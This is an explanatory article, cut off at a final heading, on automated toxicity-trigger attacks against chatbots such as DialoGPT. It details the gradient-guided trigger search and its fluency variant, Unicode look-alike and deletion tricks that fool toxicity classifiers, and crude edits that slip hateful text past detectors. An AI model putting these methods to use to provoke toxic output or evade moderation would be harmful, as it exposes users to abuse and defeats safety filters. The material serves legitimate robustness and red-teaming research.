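# Fluent and Hard-to-Notice Toxicity Triggers in Chatbot Conversations

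## Toxicity triggers and why the first ones were easy to spot

A toxicity trigger is text that makes a chatbot likely to reply with toxic language, such as insults, threats or contempt for a group of people. People can look for triggers by hand, by talking to the chatbot and provoking it. Since 2019 researchers have also used programs that search for triggers automatically. The first triggers these programs found were effective but easy to spot, because they were strings of word fragments that no one would type in a conversation. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022), Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues changed the search so that the attack would read like an ordinary turn in a chat.

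### Language models and DialoGPT

A language model is a program that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To write text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

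An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses on any subject, as opposed to one that completes a task such as booking a flight. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, described an early chatbot of this type, which they built at Microsoft. They took GPT-2 and continued its training on about 147 million exchanges from Reddit, written between 2005 and 2017. They treated each dialogue as one long text with the turns placed end to end, so that a reply is just the continuation of everything before it. If the conversation so far is the token sequence $S = x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the reply is $T = x_{m+1}, \dots, x_N$, the model's probability for that reply is

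$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}).$$

The probability of each token in a chatbot's reply depends on the user's words, so a user's turn affects the probability of every possible reply. A toxicity trigger is a turn that shifts a lot of probability onto toxic replies.

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep toxic replies out of the training data. They removed exchanges whose reply matched a long blocklist of offensive phrases and left out many Reddit forums known for offensive content. They still warned that the model could give offensive replies and tended to agree with unethical or biased statements. They withheld their code for generating replies because it sometimes produced toxic ones.

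Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, measured what the filtering had left behind. They had DialoGPT continue Reddit conversations and ran an offensive-language classifier over the replies. The classifier flagged roughly a fifth of them, although only 0.1% contained a word from a list of unsafe words. The blocklist seems to have removed the vocabulary of abuse much more thoroughly than the content. (The same classifier flagged 16.5% of the replies that people had actually written on Reddit, so part of this is plain imitation.)

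### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PP}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

or, in words, one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose a message has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The product is 0.0025, its inverse is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is about 4.5. The model did as well as if it had chosen, at each step, among four or five equally likely tokens.

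Replacing the third token with one whose probability is one in a million raises the perplexity to about 80, if the other three probabilities stay the same. One such token is enough to make a short message stand out, and a message made only of such tokens would have a perplexity of a million. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 on any text.

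### How the trigger search works

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the automatic search for triggers. A universal adversarial trigger (UAT) is a short token sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen kind of output whatever input it is attached to. Finding one requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can then copy the sequence and use it. Wallace and colleagues found triggers for text classifiers, question-answering models and GPT-2. The GPT-2 triggers were meant to elicit racist text.

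The search needs a number to improve. Let $Y$ be the set of toxic target texts, $U$ the set of things users might write, and $a$ the trigger, which comes before the user's text $u$. Wallace and colleagues looked for the trigger that minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y,\; u \in U}\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1 - p(y_k \mid a, u, y_{<k})\bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the target text $y$, and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens that come before the $k$-th.

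The sum runs over the tokens of a target text and falls as the model gives each one a higher probability. Mehrabi and colleagues wrote the objective as a sum of $\log P(y_k \mid \cdot)$ to be maximised. Both versions reward higher probabilities for the target tokens, but they weight the increases differently. For a target token with a probability of 0.01, a small increase counts about a hundred times as much in the version of Mehrabi and colleagues as in the formula printed in 2019.

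Nobody can list all toxic texts or all user inputs, so both sets must be approximated with samples. Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets as the targets and non-racist tweets as the user inputs. They then found that thirty handwritten racist statements, averaging ten tokens each, gave similar results with no user input. The attack only needs to make the model produce text similar in content to these statements. It can't reliably force one exact sentence, because a good language model fits its continuation to whatever the user has written.

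The search itself goes as follows.

1. The attacker fixes the length of the trigger and fills it with a meaningless repeated token: "the" for models that read whole words, "a" for models that read word pieces. For GPT-2 the starting point was six copies of "a".
2. The attacker runs the model on the target statements with the current trigger in front, computes the loss (the quantity above), and then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger token. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.
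3. For each position in the trigger, the attacker estimates how the loss would change if any other token stood there. With $\mathbf{e}_{adv_i}$ as the current embedding at position $i$ and $\mathbf{e}'$ as a candidate's embedding, the estimate is $[\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e}_{adv_i}]^{\mathsf{T}} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_{adv_i}} \mathcal{L}$. The candidates with the lowest values go on a shortlist.
4. The attacker puts each shortlisted token into the trigger, measures the real loss, and keeps the best few sequences. This is a beam search: it moves through the positions from left to right and carries a fixed number of the best partial solutions along.
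5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no replacement lowers the loss any further.

Step 3 makes the search practical. It builds on a method for attacking text classifiers that Ebrahimi and colleagues presented in *HotFlip* (2017). According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), computing the exact effect of every possible token swap would take a separate forward pass for each one, while estimating all the effects takes a single backward pass. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a six-token trigger has about 300,000 possible single-token swaps. Wallace and colleagues kept a shortlist of 100 tokens per position and a beam of one, so they had to measure the actual effect of only about 600 swaps in each round.

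The gradient only approximates the effect of swapping one token for another, because it describes what happens when an embedding moves a little, and a swap moves it much further. Step 4 therefore checks the shortlist against the real loss. Wallace and colleagues reported that checking several candidates instead of only the top one improved their results greatly. A wider beam helped a lot against question-answering models but hardly at all against classifiers. Wallace and colleagues had limited computing power and suspected that larger settings would have produced stronger triggers.

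The trigger for the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, was a nonsensical run of capitals and fused words ending in the name of a racial group. Wallace and colleagues labelled 63% of 100 texts generated from it explicitly racist. The group name alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of 100 texts, so most of the effect depended on the nonsense before it. On the 345-million-parameter version, the same trigger had a 58% success rate. The researchers labelled the texts themselves and conceded that such judgements are highly subjective. Each text also followed directly from the trigger, with no user input in between, which is easier for an attacker than the middle of a conversation.

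Wallace and colleagues remarked that "longer triggers are more effective, while shorter triggers are more stealthy". They measured effectiveness on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 46% with a one-word trigger, to 29.1% with three words and to 13% with ten. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern on a newer classifier, where accuracy on positive reviews fell from 89.2% to 2.4% with five tokens and to 0.4% with ten. Neither experiment varied the length of a trigger for toxic text, so applying the finding about effectiveness to chatbots is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Shorter triggers are harder for a human reader to notice, but shortening a trigger doesn't by itself lower its perplexity, which is an average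 per token, so three tokens of gibberish score as high as six.

### Why the result is gibberish

The objective above conditions on the trigger but has no term that scores the trigger itself. There are about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ sequences of six GPT-2 tokens, of which only a tiny share are English phrases, and nothing in the search favours them. The search also changes one position at a time, and a swap that lowers the loss will usually break the grammar of the neighbouring tokens. The most obvious fix, which Mehrabi and colleagues tried, is to add a term that favours English phrases.

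When Mehrabi and colleagues ran the original search, one of the triggers they obtained contained the fragment "carry morals Ukrain". None of its words is offensive, but "carry" and "morals" rarely appear together, and neither leads to "Ukrain", which is "Ukraine" or "Ukrainian" without its ending. The full trigger also begins in the middle of a word. The search can choose word pieces as easily as whole words because its vocabulary contains both.

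Mehrabi and colleagues measured this with GPT-2 and found an average perplexity of about 39 for ordinary DialoGPT conversations and about $10^7$ for the triggers from the original search. The triggers' average is some 200 times higher than the 50,257 that a model would score by giving every token equal probability. Perplexity can exceed that figure because a trained model concentrates its probability on plausible continuations and leaves far less than an even share for everything else. A few extreme cases can inflate an average, and Mehrabi and colleagues do not report the spread, but a gap of more than five orders of magnitude leaves little doubt that the triggers are less fluent.

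It is less clear why nonsense affects the model at all. Subhash and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation, in which the trigger acts like a point in the model's internal space close to the texts it was optimised to produce. They took ten groups of sentences, computed an average vector for each sentence from GPT-2's last layer, and projected the vectors into a few dimensions with a technique that tries to keep nearby vectors close together. The racist trigger landed near its thirty target texts and near racist sentences not used in the search, and away from the neutral groups.

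Two milder triggers, one about the Flat Earth theory and one about vaccination, fixed the topic more reliably than the opinion. The Flat Earth trigger, which earlier researchers had optimised, reads "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally". Both triggers lay close to sentences from either side of the argument on their subject, and the model sometimes responded by defending vaccines or a round Earth. Subhash and colleagues also fed all 24 orderings of the racist trigger's four words to OPT-350M, a different language model. Only six produced coherent racist text, five of them with the group name still at the end. So a trigger's effect depends on the order of its words as well as their theme, even though that order follows no grammar a reader would recognise. Since the ordering test covered a single trigger, all this is best treated as a hypothesis with some early support.

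Wallace and colleagues called their GPT-2 triggers nonsensical and suggested that future work look for grammatical ones, partly to make the attack harder to notice.

### Attacks written by people

People had already written natural-sounding attacks. Xu and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, paid crowdworkers to chat with several bots and goad them into unsafe replies. Each conversation ran for 14 turns, with the human speaking first. After each reply, the worker marked whether it was safe and, if not, estimated what share of the population would object to it. Three other people then checked the labels. The project collected 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances were labeled offensive, and a third of those came from the bots.

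Many workers began with profanity. Xu and colleagues considered this of little use because existing classifiers catch it easily, so they rewrote the instructions to recommend open questions on sensitive topics. In their statistical model, the new instructions raised the odds of an unsafe bot reply by about a fifth and lowered the odds of an unsafe human message by about 30%. The odds of an unsafe reply also rose by about 15% with each further utterance in a conversation, which Xu and colleagues attributed to workers discovering the weak points of the particular bot they were talking to.

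Xu and colleagues set aside 180 of the adversarial dialogues as a fixed test and had three people judge each model's replies to them. The judges rated only 52.8% of DialoGPT's replies as safe.

These attacks are fluent and fit the conversation because a person wrote each one in answer to the bot. Mehrabi and colleagues objected that the approach is costly and does not scale. The objection is fair, since the dataset required 14-turn conversations and a second round of labelling for all of them. Mehrabi and colleagues also tried attacking DialoGPT by hand and got a toxic reply in 10% of cases. They wanted a method that could generate attacks automatically and at scale, but with text that reads like a person's side of the conversation.

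### The test bed of Mehrabi and colleagues

To compare attacks, Mehrabi and colleagues set up 100 conversations of 10 turns each between two copies of DialoGPT-small, a chatbot with 117 million parameters. One copy, the adversary, attacks the other, the defender, on the third turn, when the conversation has some history for the attack to fit or disrupt. The defender's reply determines whether the attack succeeded.

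Each conversation starts from a sentence that sets the topic. Fifty of these sentences come from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations about encyclopedia subjects, and represent neutral topics. The other fifty come from a collection of Reddit discussions and represent more sensitive topics. In both the original search and the version with a language-model term, the attack is a six-token trigger.

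Three classifiers each give an utterance a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and an utterance counts as toxic if its score reaches a threshold.

- Toxic-bert is a freely available classifier from the company Unitary. Mehrabi and colleagues found it the least sensitive of the three and kept its default threshold.
- Perspective API is an online scoring service from Google. Its sensitivity is in the middle, its verdicts came closest to those of people, and its threshold is 0.5.
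- The Safety classifier comes from Xu and colleagues. It is the most sensitive, again with its default threshold.

The choice of classifier matters because there is no agreed definition of toxicity. Xu and colleagues reviewed earlier work on abusive language and found overlapping terms, incompatible labelling schemes and inconsistent datasets. Whether an attack "works" therefore always depends on the classifier or group of human judges used to assess it. Mehrabi and colleagues reported their automatic results for each classifier separately. For the attack that chooses among candidate utterances by toxicity score, they also checked whether it still succeeded when the adversary had used only one of the three classifiers.

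The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of the 100 conversations in which the defender's reply to the attack is toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues ran each attack once. With 100 conversations, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 28%, so a difference of a few points between two attacks could easily be due to chance. The set-up also favours the adversary by giving it access to the model it is attacking. An attacker facing a company's private chatbot would have to find triggers on another model and hope they also worked on the chatbot.

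## What "hard to notice" means, and to whom

Mehrabi and colleagues called their attacks "imperceptible", a word from research on image classifiers, where it had a fairly exact meaning. Researchers who moved on to text kept the word but had to change its meaning, and it means something different again for a chatbot.

### From images to edited text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model makes a mistake on it. In the traditional definition, which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes to Szegedy and colleagues, people must be unable to perceive the alteration. In practice researchers limit the distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $\tilde{x}$:

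$$\mathcal{G}(x, \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is some measure of difference and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference they allow. This works well for images, because a program can shift thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see.

Replacing even one letter of a text is visible, unlike a slight change to a pixel. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) pointed out that people and grammar-checking software easily spot invalid words and broken syntax. Many researchers therefore required attacks to preserve a text's meaning instead of its appearance. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) divides text attacks into those that aim for visual imperceptibility and those that aim for semantic imperceptibility. A semantic attack might turn "the film was dull" into "the movie was tedious". Readers can see the edit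 if they compare the two sentences, but both are clearly negative reviews, so a classifier that labels them differently has made a mistake.

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly check this with stand-ins for human judgement. Some count the edits, and others measure how close the two texts are in meaning, for instance by comparing their embeddings.

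None of these measures applies to the attack of Mehrabi and colleagues, because it has no original text. The adversary writes a complete utterance that is visible to anyone reading the conversation, so the attack goes unnoticed only if observers don't recognize the utterance as an attack. Mehrabi and colleagues call the utterance imperceptible if it is fluent (well-formed), relevant (it answers what came before) and leaves the conversation coherent (the whole still makes sense). *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* cites earlier work that groups the constraints on text attacks into semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion. Semantics and overlap compare a text with its original, so only grammaticality and non-suspicion carry over to a chatbot.

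Mehrabi and colleagues also claim that anomaly-detection software can't easily catch their attacks. So they use "imperceptible" to mean both that a text is fluent and fits the conversation, and that software or people fail to notice it. Their definition doesn't require harmless wording, though many readers would probably expect that too.

### Characters that people cannot see

Text can be imperceptible in the literal sense too. Computers store each character as a numeric code, and different codes can look the same on a screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, defined an imperceptible change as a change to the stored codes that either leaves the displayed text exactly as it was or alters it too subtly for the average reader using common fonts. They tested four kinds:

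- invisible characters, such as a space of zero width;
- look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a";
- reorderings, which use the control characters meant for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts, so that the stored order differs from the displayed order;
- deletions, where the attacker adds a character and then a backspace that removes it from view.

A classifier scored a sentence that called its reader a coward and a fool as 96.8% toxic. A few deletions lowered the score to 8.2%, though the sentence looked the same to a person. Boucher and colleagues also attacked IBM's toxicity classifier with 250 toxic sentences. Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced its performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the tokenizer discards them.

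The attacks by Boucher and colleagues gave the software a different text from the one a person sees, and people could still read the insult. A fluent trigger instead gives the chatbot and the human reader the same words. Boucher and colleagues defended against their attacks by turning each altered text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every attack on a translation model except some that used look-alike characters, but it lowered the model's quality score on ordinary text by 6.2%. The defence doesn't carry over to fluent triggers, which have nothing in their encoding to clean up.

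Newer models have closed part of the gap by themselves. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular language models can recognize when a look-alike has replaced the usual character. They still failed on some look-alikes, including a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily.

### Who has to miss the attack

Boucher and colleagues specify the observer in their definition as the average reader using common fonts. Mehrabi and colleagues don't specify one, and in a private chat it is hard to say who the observer would be, because the only person present is the user, who is also the attacker. Someone or something else could still intervene in several ways before the attack takes effect.

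The most obvious detector is an input filter, a program that checks each message before the chatbot answers, for instance by measuring perplexity or toxicity. Whether a trigger is hard to notice depends on what the filter measures. A filter that looks for high perplexity will usually let a fluent insult through, and a toxicity classifier may miss gibberish that contains no offensive words.

A moderator who reads logs has more information than an input filter, because the toxic reply appears right below the message that caused it. Even if the trigger is perfectly natural, the moderator can see that something went wrong, but may not be able to tell that the user intended it. That matters if the company wants to ban attackers or decide whether to blame the user or the model. The chatbot's operator can also check replies automatically, which can stop an attack that nobody noticed in the input.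 Mehrabi and colleagues describe detection as "rather straightforward", since the defender can run a toxicity classifier on its own response before sending it.

Mehrabi and colleagues add voice assistants to the list. A speech recogniser turns sound into words, so whatever reaches the chatbot has to resemble human language, and they argue that the gibberish from the original search can't work there. This is plausible, because a trigger that includes "Ukrain" depends on a particular word piece, and a recogniser would probably write "Ukraine" instead, which changes the tokens. But the experiments used only text, so they don't show how well the fluent attacks would survive being spoken and transcribed. Unlike the other observers, a speech recogniser doesn't judge what is said, so an insult or a change of subject can get through if it uses ordinary words.

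The attacker could also trick someone else into sending the text, for example by posting it online as a fun thing to ask a chatbot. Boucher and colleagues considered this route for their own attacks and found that it works poorly with deletions, because most systems don't copy deleted characters to the clipboard. For a toxicity trigger, the person who pastes it has to find it unremarkable, so fluency and harmless wording both matter. Making the text fit the conversation is harder. Mehrabi and colleagues have the adversary write its utterance for one conversation, and they did not test whether the same utterance works in someone else's.

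### Triggering by accident

Ordinary users may also send a trigger without an attacker being involved. Mehrabi and colleagues raise this case to argue that their defence would benefit regular users too. Since no one is being deceived, what matters is whether people would write the sentence on their own.

Perplexity gives a rough idea of the difference. If a six-token text has a perplexity of 39 under a model, the average for ordinary DialoGPT conversations, its probability is one in $39^6$, or about one in 3.5 billion. At the gibberish triggers' perplexity of $10^7$, the probability is one in $10^{42}$. Many ordinary sentences are about as improbable as the first text, and a busy chatbot receives lots of them every day, but a user would almost certainly never type a particular string of gibberish by chance.

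There is some evidence that ordinary text is enough to trigger toxic output. In the test by Xu and colleagues, DialoGPT gave offensive replies to Reddit conversations that were not written as attacks on it. Mehrabi and colleagues also ran GPT-2 on the 100,000 prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings, and noted that the prompts caused toxic output although the set-up was not adversarial. Neither result shows how often ordinary users would write the kind of utterance that the attack produces. The adversary's success rate can't be used as an estimate for an average user, because the adversary generates ten candidates and chooses among them by toxicity score.

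### Four hard cases

An attack that is imperceptible in one sense is often imperceptible in the others, but not always. The table shows which senses apply to the four attacks, assuming that all four produce a toxic reply.

| Attack | Fluent | Fits the conversation | Harmless wording | Missed by software | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult that answers the previous turn | Yes | Yes | No | By a perplexity filter, but probably not by a toxicity classifier | No |
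| A well-formed sentence off the topic | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |
| A polite question that draws a toxic reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it checks only the input | Yes, until they see the reply |
| Gibberish in a log that nobody reads | No | No | Often | Only if there is no perplexity filter | Yes |

The insult is the most awkward case for the definition of Mehrabi and colleagues, because it can meet all three of their requirements. Their own attack also came close to using insults. Its most effective version picks the most toxic of the ten candidates, and these utterances had an average toxicity score of 0.61 on Perspective API, above the threshold for "toxic". A moderator would hardly call such a message imperceptible, but she might take it for a user's ordinary rudeness and not suspect a program behind it.

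An off-topic sentence fails on relevance, but people change the subject all the time, so it is weak evidence of an attack. Its perplexity will look normal if software scores the sentence alone. An abrupt change of subject will raise the perplexity if the software instead scores the sentence as a continuation of the conversation, as DialoGPT does when it writes a reply.

The polite question is hard to notice in every sense, so it is difficult to call it an attack. One user could send it to provoke the chatbot and another out of curiosity, and no check on the text could distinguish the two, so a defender would do better to fix the chatbot's answer than to look for the attacker.

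Gibberish in a chat log goes unnoticed only if nobody reads the log. That is enough for an attacker who just wants to see the toxic reply. But if the attacker publishes the exchange to embarrass the company, readers will see the gibberish too, and they may well take a toxic reply to nonsense less seriously than one to a normal question.

### Whether attackers need to hide

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argued that much of the research on text attacks demands imperceptibility without a realistic threat that calls for it. They considered someone who wants to post an offensive message past a detection system. This person wants to fool the detector and get the offensive meaning across, and does not care how many changes the message contains. They therefore ranked fooling the detector, preserving the meaning and using few queries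 above making small changes and keeping text quality high (measured by perplexity and grammar errors).

They supported this with a crude attack of their own. It inserts spaces or stray characters into words, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and adds distracting words such as "peace" at the end. On a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, it fooled the classifier 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per message. TextFooler, a well-known attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded 10.4% of the time with about 78 queries. An existing attack that scrambles letters beat both, fooling the classifier 85.4% of the time at its stronger setting. But when people judged whether toxic messages had kept their meaning, on a scale up to 2, the crude attack scored 1.98, the letter scrambler 1.03 at that setting, and TextFooler 0.87.

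The opposite position is that most harmful text has human readers. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) argued that attacks on systems that interact with people should produce text that is valid, meaning that it keeps the original's meaning for readers, and natural, meaning that it seems to come from a person. A phishing email in strange English may pass the spam filter and still fool nobody. The 378 people they surveyed recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered, so most of these attacks would fail wherever someone reads the text with care. Chen and colleagues had already conceded that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. The two groups mainly disagree about how much naturalness should count when it conflicts with the other goals.

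Both sides had in mind texts that carry a harmful message to a reader, but with a toxicity trigger the harmful text is the chatbot's reply. The trigger itself doesn't have to mean anything, so the objection of Chen and colleagues is even stronger in a private chat without a filter than in their own example. The argument of Dyrmishi and colleagues applies once someone reads the trigger, whether a moderator or the person tricked into sending it. If there is a filter, the attacker only has to get the trigger past it, and a perplexity filter requires much less than a person would.

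Chen and colleagues also separated the security role of adversarial texts from their other roles, such as testing how a model handles the variety of things users write. They recommended that attacks use only the detector's final decisions when the purpose is security, and have full access to the model when the purpose is to improve it. Mehrabi and colleagues present their work as relevant to both attackers and regular users, but their adversary has full access to the chatbot, which fits the purpose of improving the model better. Their requirement that triggers look natural also fits that purpose better, since a chatbot that gives toxic answers to normal sentences has a problem even if nobody is attacking it.

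## Fluency: adding a language-model term to the search

The original trigger search by Wallace and colleagues rewards only toxic replies. Of the other properties a hidden attack needs, fluency is the easiest to add because a language model can already score it. Mehrabi and colleagues kept this search and added a term to its objective that rewards triggers to which a language model assigns high probability. They called this version UAT-LM.

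### The objective

Let $a = a_1, \dots, a_m$ be the trigger, with $m = 6$, and let $Y$ be the set of toxic target texts. The UAT-LM search looks for the trigger that maximises

$$f_{\text{UAT-LM}}(a) = \sum_{y \in Y}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_k \mid a, y_{<k}) \;+\; \sum_{y \in Y}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid a_{<j}).$$

The first double sum is the attack term from the original search. The second is the fluency term, which adds up the log probability the model assigns to each trigger token given the trigger tokens before it. A log probability is never above zero, so each improbable token lowers the total.

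The inner sum of the fluency term equals $-m \ln \mathrm{PP}(a)$, where $\mathrm{PP}(a)$ is the trigger's perplexity. For a six-token trigger, cutting the perplexity to a tenth raises this sum by $6 \ln 10$, or about 13.8. The term covers only the trigger's tokens, so it does not reward a trigger for responding to the previous turn of the conversation. Both terms of the formula use the same model parameters, so the model under attack also computes the fluency score.

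### What the sum amounts to

The fluency term's inner sum does not contain $y$. It has the same value for every target text, and the outer sum simply adds it $|Y|$ times. The two terms therefore combine, target by target, into a single probability:

$$f_{\text{UAT-LM}}(a) = \sum_{y \in Y}\bigl[\log P(y \mid a) + \log P(a)\bigr] = \sum_{y \in Y} \log P(a, y).$$

Here $P(a, y)$ is the probability that the model, with no preceding text, would write the trigger and then the toxic text. So UAT-LM searches for the trigger that maximizes this probability.

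Dividing by the number of targets doesn't change which trigger wins, and it makes the balance between the two aims easier to see. A more general objective would be

$$f_{\lambda}(a) = \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y} \log P(y \mid a) + \lambda \log P(a),$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight that the attacker can choose. The original search has $\lambda = 0$ and UAT-LM has $\lambda = 1$. Mehrabi and colleagues included no such weight, so they had no way to ask for a little more fluency at the cost of some attack strength, or the reverse. The repetition over $Y$ matters here too. If they had added $\log P(a)$ only once, then with thirty target texts, the number that Wallace and colleagues settled on, fluency would have had a weight of one thirtieth.

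With a weight of 1 and a single target text $y$, the search maximizes $P(a, y) = P(a \mid y)\,P(y)$. Since $P(y)$, the probability that $y$ follows six tokens, whatever they are, is the same for all triggers, the best trigger is the six tokens most likely to have come before $y$. If $y$ is abusive, those tokens may well be abusive too, because people who write one abusive sentence have often just written another, and a model trained on their posts should reproduce the pattern. Mehrabi and colleagues did observe that the added term made the triggers more toxic.

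The derivation depends on the logarithms of the target probabilities. With the $\log(1 - p)$ that Wallace and colleagues printed, a target token with a probability of 0.01 contributes about $-0.01$ instead of $-4.6$. If an attacker added the fluency term to that formula without giving it a small weight, the search would optimize almost entirely for fluency.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the first five tokens of a trigger are "why do some people always" and the search has to choose the sixth. The two candidates are the fragment "Ukrain" and the word "complain". The first five tokens add the same amount to both scores, so the table leaves them out.

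| | "Ukrain" | "complain" |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the target texts after the trigger | −28.0 | −31.0 |
| Probability of the sixth token after the first five | 0.0000001 | 0.02 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −16.1 | −3.9 |
| Score in the original search | −28.0 | −31.0 |
| Score in UAT-LM | −44.1 | −34.9 |

The original search picks the fragment, which makes the target texts about 20 times as probable as the word does. UAT-LM picks the word, which is 200,000 times as probable as the fragment in that position. In natural logarithms, the fragment's advantage is 3 and the word's is 12.2, so the word scores higher for any weight $\lambda$ above roughly 0.25.

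Suppose the first five tokens are gibberish left over from earlier rounds. Hardly anything is probable after gibberish, so "complain" might drop to one in a million while "Ukrain" stays at one in ten million. The word's advantage shrinks to 2.3, less than 3, and UAT-LM picks the fragment. So the fluency term can only reward a sensible word if its neighbours are sensible too.

### How fluent the triggers became

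Mehrabi and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the average perplexity of the attacks. The table also includes UTSC-1, an attack in which DialoGPT writes a whole utterance around a single trigger word.

| Text | Average perplexity | Multiple of ordinary DialoGPT text |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers from the original search (UAT) | about 10,000,000 | about 260,000 |
| UAT-LM triggers | about 10,000 | about 260 |
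| UTSC-1 utterances | about 160 | about 4 |
| DialoGPT conversations without an attack | about 39 | 1 |

The language-model term lowered the average perplexity a thousandfold, but only to about a fifth of the 50,257 that uniform guessing would give. A typical UAT-LM token has a probability of one in 10,000, and a filter that compared messages with ordinary chat would easily detect triggers with that average perplexity.

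Counting sequences gives a fairer measure of the term's effect. A six-token trigger with a perplexity of $10^4$ has a probability of $10^{-24}$. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most $10^{24}$ of the $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ possible sequences, or about one in 16,000, can be that probable. The term moved the search into this fraction. By the same calculation, at most 3.5 billion sequences can have a perplexity of 39 or lower, so nearly everything in the region that UAT-LM reached is still nonsense.

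A few outliers could also account for the UAT-LM average. If 99 triggers had a perplexity of 100 and one had a perplexity of a million, the average would be about 10,000, even though 99 of the triggers were fairly fluent. There is some reason to expect a wide spread, because *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexities from near zero to 100,000 among the three-word triggers considered in its search.

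The comparison also favours DialoGPT's text, which scored 39, because DialoGPT is based on GPT-2, the model that computed the perplexities. Messages from real users, with their typing errors and slang, would probably score higher. That would narrow the gap between UTSC-1 and genuine chat, but it could hardly make UAT-LM look fluent.

### Why changing one token at a time falls short

Mehrabi and colleagues warned that their objective does not guarantee fluent triggers. Part of the problem is that a search changing one token at a time may never reach an English phrase, even one that scores higher than any gibberish.

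The phrases "I really love this old house" and "what is wrong with you people" each have six words, and no word is in the same place in both. To get from one to the other by single swaps, the search has to pass through mixtures such as "what really love this old house", which are less probable than either phrase. It accepts a swap only if the total score goes up, so the gain in attack strength has to outweigh any loss in fluency. If no swap raises the score, the search stops. Changing two tokens at once would help, but a six-token trigger has about 38 billion possible double swaps, compared with 300,000 single swaps.

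The shortlist causes a further problem. The gradient that ranks possible replacements reflects how a token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, but not how probable the token itself is given the tokens before it. For the last token of the trigger, the gradient of the fluency term is therefore zero, so a fluent word is considered only if the attack term alone puts it on the shortlist. In the GPT-2 search of Wallace and colleagues, the shortlist held 100 of 50,257 tokens. Mehrabi and colleagues describe no change to the shortlisting step, so UAT-LM probably inherited the problem.

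Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, identified this defect and fixed it. Their algorithm, ARCA, searches for a prompt and a reply together, for instance a non-toxic prompt that starts with a celebrity's name and a toxic reply to it. Since the reply is part of the search, its tokens have to be probable after the prompt, and the gradient leaves out just that. ARCA splits the score of a candidate token into two parts:

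- The probability of the candidate after the preceding tokens. One run of the model gives this exactly for the whole vocabulary.
- Everything that depends on the later tokens. ARCA estimates this with gradients, which it averages over several randomly chosen tokens because a single gradient is a poor guide to distant replacements.

The attacker can also choose a weight for the probability of the reply and add perplexity terms to the objective. Jones and colleagues found hundreds of prompts that made a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 produce toxic statements about celebrities, and many of these prompts drew similar replies from GPT-3, a later and larger model. ARCA found more examples of the behaviours they looked for than two earlier search methods.

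ARCA still replaces one token at a time, and its prompts still read oddly. A search for French prompts with English replies found "faire affluent lieu versdu". That search asked for French words, so it is weak evidence about how well a perplexity term would work, but the toxic prompts about celebrities also tended to follow English word order without making sense. Fixing the shortlist seems to strengthen the search, but replacing one token at a time still seems to make it hard to move from one fluent phrase to another.

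### Searching inside a text generator

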